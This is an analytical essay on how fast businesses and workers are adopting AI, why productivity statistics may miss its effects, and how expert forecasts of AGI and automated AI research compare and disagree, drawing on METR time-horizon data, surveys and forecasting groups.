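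The second version asked about AI in "any of its business functions", which gave much higher figures from the start. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the survey, gives 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to jump by more than two-thirds in the autumn of 2025, but most of that change came from the wording.

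The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison wondered whether the new wording would affect the answers. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have made much difference.

The share of firms using AI doubled in about 18 months under the old question, and would double in about 21 months at the rate of increase under the second. METR's time horizon has recently doubled in about four months. The comparison is a little unfair because the share of firms can't exceed 100%, while a model's time horizon has no upper limit, but adoption is still far below 100%.

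Firms have also predicted their own adoption quite well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate in June was about the same. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a supplement to the survey from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI and the expected share six months later was 22%. The actual share in July was between 21% and 22%. If better models had suddenly persuaded many firms to adopt AI, these forecasts would probably have been too low.

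Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison calculates that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it by October 2026, compared with 23% of those with one to four. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, who analysed the supplement, found that 18% of firms used AI, and that the figure rose to 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. AI use also varies by industry. In spring 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at nearly 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

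Many firms that don't report using AI may also have employees who use it. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) describes a household survey in which the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025. The share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%, so personal use seems to be spreading a little faster than use at work.

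### What firms report about money and staff

A firm that uses AI to write an occasional advertisement counts as an adopter, but it may not earn more as a result. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its small-business training programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of them used AI, up from 77% a year earlier, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. These owners had chosen to take a business course and aren't representative of small firms, which helps explain why their adoption rate is so far above the Census Bureau's figure.

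In that survey, 93% of AI users reported a positive effect on their business. The positive share was smaller in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, where the question was more specifically about money. There, 44% of small and medium-sized firms described AI's financial effect as mostly or completely positive, 22% said the good and bad effects were equal, and 27% reported no effect so far.

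Both surveys rely on owners' judgement, and METR's first trial is a reason for caution about such judgements. Revenue rose in 2025 at 68% of firms that used AI often and at 37% of firms that rarely or never used it. PYMNTS doesn't claim that AI caused the difference, and a growing firm may have more money and more reason to try new tools.

In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their staff, while 6% had fewer employees and 5% had added positions because of it. PYMNTS asked about a wider range of decisions and found that, because of AI, about a quarter of firms had decided not to fill a full-time job, ended a contract, cut someone's hours or laid someone off. Skipping a hire was about four times as common as a layoff.

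Hires that firms decide not to make are easy to miss. Suppose an accounting firm usually takes on one graduate every summer, but this year its staff use AI to do the work instead. Nobody loses a job, the owner may truthfully report that the workforce hasn't changed, and customers notice nothing. The only person affected is a graduate who never learns that the job would have existed. If many firms did the same, employment among young people would fall long before layoffs rose.

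These surveys can't show how large that effect is, because they cover small firms, don't follow workers, and rely on owners to imagine what they would have done without AI. An owner who didn't hire may also have been worried about sales or interest rates and cited AI as a convenient explanation. Payroll records that follow workers by age and occupation would be better evidence, as long as researchers could separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects young workers.

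### National productivity and free chatbots

Gains at individual firms can be real and still hardly affect national statistics. In a hypothetical calculation, suppose 32% of employees work at firms that use AI, a quarter of their work involves it, and AI cuts the time for that work by 20%. The saving across the economy is:

0.32 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.016, or 1.6% of all working time

If this saving built up over three years, it would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That would be valuable, but productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so economists would struggle to identify AI's contribution even if they knew all three assumptions were right. The calculation also assumes that saved time turns into more output, which Demirer and colleagues' figures on software give some reason to doubt.

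Productivity statistics can also miss benefits to consumers. They are based on gross domestic product (GDP), which mostly values goods and services at the price people pay, so a free chatbot's answer adds almost nothing directly. If a couple get a holiday plan from a free chatbot instead of paying a consultant $200 for an equally good one, they are $200 better off, but measured spending on planning falls by $200. GDP needn't fall overall, because they may spend the money on something else, but the statistics still don't include the benefit of getting the plan for free.

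The PYMNTS survey suggests that some customers are already doing this. Small firms that often used AI estimated that they saved the equivalent of 16% of their revenue by using it instead of paying for outside help, but lost 7% because customers used AI instead of their services. Customers can gain from making this switch, but they don't always get an equally good result, and 14% of firms said that people now paid them to fix what AI had produced.

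Economists can estimate the value of a free service by asking how much money people would need to give it up. About half of American adults, roughly 130 million people, use chatbots. If they would need an average of $10 a month to give them up, the benefit would be worth about $16 billion a year, or about 0.05% of American GDP. At $100 a month, it would be about 0.5%. Consumer benefits could therefore be large for many households and still add little to overall economic growth.

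Such answers aren't very reliable. METR asked its technical workers a related question, and the median answer was that they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. Some said they would give up more than their whole estimated wage, and METR considers the evidence weak. People may also value a tool because they wrongly believe it saves them time. But somebody who finds a chatbot pleasant or reassuring still benefits, even if it saves no time.

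### Which measures kept pace

Some measures of AI use have grown very fast. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Developers produced about 1.7 times as many pull requests over the same months, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Part of the increase came from developers switching from Cursor, whose cost the researchers couldn't include.

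The table compares the main measures with the two capability curves. Most periods are close to a year, but some are shorter or longer. The figures for ChatGPT's users come from OpenAI itself.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | One year at the recent pace | About 8 times | METR |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | One year at the recent pace | 14 to 15 points | Epoch AI |
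| Claude Code spending per developer at one company | July 2025 to April 2026 | About 20 times | He and colleagues |
| US adults using AI at least six days a week | March to August 2026 | 2.4 times (8% to 19%) | Edelman |
| Pull requests per developer at one company | Early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.1 times, of which AI explains about 1.5 | He and colleagues |
| Technical workers' own estimate of AI's value | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5 times (1.3 to 2) | METR |
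| ChatGPT's weekly users | July 2025 to November 2026 | At least 1.4 times | OpenAI |
| US firms using AI | November 2025 to October 2026 | 1.4 times (17.3% to 24.6%) | Kent Applied |
| Use of new apps soon after launch | Since mid-2025 | No increase | Demirer and colleagues |

Only spending at the one company and near-daily use kept pace with the time horizon. Near-daily use can't keep growing this fast for long, because two more five-month periods of the same growth would take it past 100% of adults. The number of firms using AI and the amount of work programmers completed grew much more slowly.

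The difference looks smaller when progress is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by a similar number of points each year. The share of firms using AI has also risen fairly steadily, by about seven percentage points in eleven months. But there is no way to convert index points into a number of firms, so this comparison doesn't show whether adoption is keeping up. Use of new apps hadn't grown at all, so it lagged behind progress on either scale.

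## What experts predict, and why they disagree

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Earlier that year, the typical member of a large expert panel had expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in about 2050. The two groups disagree less than the 23-year gap suggests, because they were predicting different things. AGI roughly means AI that can do mental work as well as people can, but forecasters disagree about how much of that work it must do and how well.

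### What models will be able to do

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, made unusually specific predictions in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, match human experts across many industries before the end of that year, and often outperform them by the end of 2027. He relied heavily on METR's time horizons. METR had first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so reaching eight hours by mid-2026 meant doubling about every six months.

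The panel that expected AGI in 2050 belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed it in April and May 2026. The survey's definition of AGI excludes an AI that is only as good as the average accountant or lawyer. According to Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, AGI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of their field on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

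The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Since 2050 is the median date under that assumption, the overall chance of AGI by then is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so the panel leaned slightly towards AGI not existing by 2050. The institute also asked superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and their median under the same assumption was 2047.

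Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a less demanding definition. He has described "minimal AGI" as an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. In November 2026 he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Researchers had been using AI to produce a series of scientific results at the time. In one of them, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. The proof had passed independent technical checks by 27 November, but the institute that offers a $1 million prize for solving the problem had not yet recognised it.

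Karpathy gave a much later date in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He estimated that AGI, or AI that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, was about a decade away. He thought agents still lacked basic abilities, such as learning continually from their work. He also recalled that at Tesla, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, took about as much work as reaching 90% had. He doesn't appear to have withdrawn the estimate, although his April 2026 post about the two groups of users was enthusiastic about coding agents.

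Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". He grades his predictions every year, and he counted two of the ten he made in 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. As Lee points out, it isn't clear how he could grade the AGI prediction.

### When AI will automate AI research

An AI company could automate its own research long before AI could do everyone else's job. OpenAI has set a date for this, though it is more a target than a forecast. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in autumn 2025 that the company expected to have the equivalent of a research intern by September 2026 and a system capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that the later system could set its own research questions.

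OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and its figures show that the intern still needed direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

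The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that described, month by month, how AI might come to automate its own development. The group now forecasts several milestones, including the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

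In its summer update, the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to calculate such a date. It starts with the speed-up that AI gives programmers today, u, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a constant rate:

months until the automated coder = D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is how many times as fast AI currently makes programmers, U is the speed-up at which it could replace them, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and D at 5. The ratio of U − 1 to u − 1 is then 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the inputs. It would take 33 months if AI currently made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, or 42 months if u were still 2 but the doubling time were ten months.

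In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development. By then, they think, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

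Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be two years away and would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", according to Semafor. In September, he called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reports, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A slowdown would make the dates in this group of forecasts wrong, but it wouldn't show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

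Slowing down may be harder than it sounds. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power used for it fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, and that work made up about 85% of the drop.

### Reasons to expect less

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because of cost. Developers made large gains after 2024 by using more reinforcement learning and by letting models reason for longer. Reinforcement learning had been a small part of training costs, so companies could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. Once it becomes a large part, every further multiplication is expensive. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning.

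Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different objection. He told the French publication Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text alone can't teach it this. Unlike Ord's prediction, LeCun's has no date, and it is hard to refute with rising test scores. A model could fall short of human intelligence as LeCun understands it and still do most of an AI researcher's work.

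Few people give dates for effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to take decades, and Lambert about fifty years.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser | AI works alone for a full day | Mid-2026 | The trend continues |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace AI researchers | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
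| Legg | AI does typical human mental tasks | By 2028 | 65% probability |
| Karpathy | AI does any economically valuable task | About 2035 | A rough estimate |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals on most non-physical work | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy and society | Over decades | Progress in methods may be much faster |

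### Do sceptics misjudge exponential growth?

Schrittwieser thought many people doubted AI progress because they didn't understand exponential growth. He compared the discussion of AI to the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made it obvious. In his view, people made the same mistake when they noticed little difference between two models in conversation and concluded that AI had stopped improving.

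Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiments in 1975, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. They showed people a series, such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to estimate its value some years later. This series multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so after five more years it would reach about 22,000. Typically, about two-thirds of people gave answers less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

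Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman's *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) found a similar mistake in people's finances. It used American surveys that asked people what they would expect to repay on a $1,000 purchase over a year, and what interest rate those payments implied. Someone who repays $1,200 in twelve equal instalments might guess 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes less after each payment. Nearly everyone guessed too low. Households that made larger mistakes also borrowed more and saved less, although this doesn't prove that the mistakes caused the borrowing.

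Even a professional forecaster can make this kind of error. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests that people write down what they expect and compare it with what happens. Otherwise they may forget how badly they underestimated the growth.

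But the experiments don't show whether AI progress will continue. Wagenaar and Sagaria chose the rule for their series, so there was a correct answer, whereas nobody chose a rule for METR's chart. Someone who guesses 500 for the pollution index has made an arithmetic mistake, but Ord understands the arithmetic and thinks rising costs will change the trend. The bias may explain why some people are surprised by AI, but it doesn't refute a particular argument for a slowdown.

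### Why early growth can't reveal a ceiling

An epidemic grows exponentially only while there are plenty of people left to infect. If 1,000 people had Covid-19 and the number doubled every three days, the total would pass the world's population in about ten weeks. It was badly wrong to ignore the early growth or to expect it to continue at the same rate until summer.

A logistic curve describes growth that starts out exponential and then levels off:

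h(t) = K × σ(r(t − t₀))

Here h is the time horizon at time t, K is its ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time when h reaches half of K. The function σ is the same logistic function that METR's formula uses for the chance of success on a task, but here it describes growth over time.

Long before t₀, the number inside σ is very negative, and for such numbers σ(x) is almost the same as e^x. The formula then becomes:

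h(t) ≈ (K × e^(−r·t₀)) × e^(r·t)

Early on, a logistic curve is approximately an exponential with a starting value of K × e^(−r·t₀), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the curve's midpoint. We can estimate the starting value and the growth rate from early data, but we can't separate K from t₀. A low ceiling that the curve will soon approach fits the data about as well as a high ceiling that is years away.

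Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour that at first doubles every four months. The table shows how the horizon grows with no ceiling and with each of two ceilings.

| Months from the start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 64 hours | 39 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 487 hours | 84 hours |
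| 48 | 4,096 hours | 2,906 hours | 98 hours |

After a year, the lowest figure is only about 7% below the highest, and METR's estimates are far too uncertain to detect a difference that small. Even when the horizon has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened only from 4 months to about 4.4 months. By the time the slowdown is obvious, the curve may be halfway to the ceiling.

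This doesn't mean that AI progress is near a limit, because nobody knows where the limit is, whereas epidemiologists knew that Covid-19 couldn't infect more people than there were. Developers may also find a new method just as an old one stops producing gains, as they seem to have done with reasoning models in 2024. Progress can then look like one long exponential even though the gains from each method level off.

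### Who has been right so far

Schrittwieser predicted that by mid-2026 AI models would be able to complete a full day's work on their own. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 reached that mark in February. He had assumed faster growth than METR's long-run trend, but growth at this success rate was faster still. At an 80% success rate, his prediction failed. Even a generous estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is only half a working day, so someone who expected to hand over a day's work and get it back finished would have been disappointed.

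Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked predictions by AI experts, superforecasters, company leaders and himself. Most underestimated progress. Some figures in the table are forecasts he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel on the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
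| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

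Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can train models intensively. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the result. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected such progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

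Marcus had a stronger case in September 2026, when he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. A model can solve famous mathematical problems and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs, so a sceptic who was wrong about mathematics could still be right about AGI.

Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, but only slightly. Todd suggests that things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. If we stretch Amodei's two years by the same factor of one to three, powerful AI would arrive between the starts of 2028 and 2032. This is a rough guide, because a rule that worked for short predictions may not work for longer ones.

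In summer 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at about 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, depending on which measures it counted. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario was less accurate on politics. It had China merging its AI companies into one national effort, which had not happened. Its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey the group used showed no increase, although the group thinks AI has become much more prominent and that it may have chosen a poor measure.

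The title *AI 2027* makes the scenario sound like a firmer prediction than it was. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd describes the scenario as the single most likely course of events, which can come earlier than the median if there is a small chance of a very long delay.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on what it is compared with. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the original scenario's forecast with the length of tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the forecast too optimistic by a factor of more than 100. The forecasters had warned that real work tasks might prove harder than benchmark tasks of the same length.

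The main AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires an AI to do well on several demanding tests, including assembling a model car with a robot. The median forecast moved from 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, a delay roughly as long as the time that had passed. During the same period, AI models scored higher on benchmarks than most forecasts had predicted. Forecasters may have underestimated progress in mathematics while overestimating progress in robotics, or they may have concluded that high test scores meant less than they had thought.

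The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in late 2029. By the end of the year, he expected a superhuman researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but swings this large show that the evidence doesn't determine a date.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

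The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI helping to build better AI, which would then help even more. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They revised their forecasts in response, but such a surprising result is also a reason to check the measurement.

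That measurement is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices in the analysis. With models from all developers included, it is 1.4 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may therefore exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison.

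METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. But companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Outsiders can't settle this from METR's report, because Anthropic removed the reasons behind the 80% figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

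Doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power for training:

growth in capability = growth from better methods + growth from more computing power

Suppose each contributes 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 without buying computers any faster, researchers must raise the contribution from better methods from 1 unit to 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, a simple formula is:

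speed of finding methods = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers must do nine times as much work to find methods three times as fast. Cotra's range is about four to nine times, but she raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR calls those polls very weak evidence, and had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions (METR, 2026). The programmers' misjudgements in METR's 2025 trial are another reason for caution.

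Cotra's formula also assumes that researchers can always make up for limited computing power by working more. If they mostly have to wait for experiments to finish, even a hundredfold increase in their work might not triple the rate of discovery. In that case, either AI is also helping them run better experiments or something other than AI explains more of the acceleration.

OpenAI has published more detailed figures about its own research, in which agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. Agents had become more successful at tasks of several lengths since January, and so many researchers asked them for technical help that one support team stopped holding office hours. But agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, which could be partly because the company had more computers. OpenAI expects overall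 progress to rise more slowly than these figures, since the work AI can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

AI is probably speeding up research at these companies, but it's unclear by how much. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher will arrive, and most results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. After noticing similar agreement in the summer, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

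### What new data could settle

By the end of 2027, we should know much more about whether time horizons are still doubling quickly. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, doubling every four months would bring the best horizon to about 512 hours by December 2027, or three months of full-time work. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 116 hours, or three weeks. If Ord is right, growth should slow during 2027. METR will need much longer tasks to tell these outcomes apart.

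Figures from real work would be even more useful. The 33-fold gap between estimated horizons and real tasks at OpenAI is about five doublings. If the length of the real tasks also doubled every four months, it would reach today's estimates in 20 months. If it kept growing as slowly as it did between June and October 2026, the gap would widen. OpenAI has published this series twice and could continue it.

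More data could also show whether AI is accelerating research. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real and the company releases the resulting models, scores for public models should soon rise faster than 14 to 15 points a year. If other companies use AI as heavily without speeding up, AI is less likely to be the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times.

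Better measurements won't settle disagreements about definitions. Suppose in 2028 an AI can do the mental tasks of an average office worker but is worse than the best tenth of professionals at a fifth of non-physical work. Legg could say AGI had arrived, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would have to say it hadn't, even if they agreed about everything the AI could do. A forecast of AGI without a definition, such as Benaich's, can't be right or wrong until somebody decides what it meant.

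### How fast and slow forecasts can both be right

Forecasters who disagree about dates can both be right if they are predicting different things. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every four months and the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year. In two years, the horizon would be 64 times as long, and the share of firms using AI would have risen from about 25% to about 41%. Predictions of extremely rapid progress in models and of gradual adoption would both have been correct.

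Most of the forecasters whom Todd checked underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, but they correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd had also written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

Some people hold both views. Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, expects AI to advance extremely quickly and institutions to respond slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello.

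Science may face a similar delay. Inc. Russia reports that as AI produces more theoretical results, scientists must spend more time checking and interpreting them. A physicist could quickly have ten promising new theories and still need years to test them.

The two kinds of forecast would conflict if AI could remove most of the obstacles to its own adoption, as an AI able to do all white-collar work might. The law could still keep AI out of some jobs, but an AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new building to use a model in its own research. If the fast forecasts are right, the largest early changes will happen inside a few companies, where most chatbot users won't see them.
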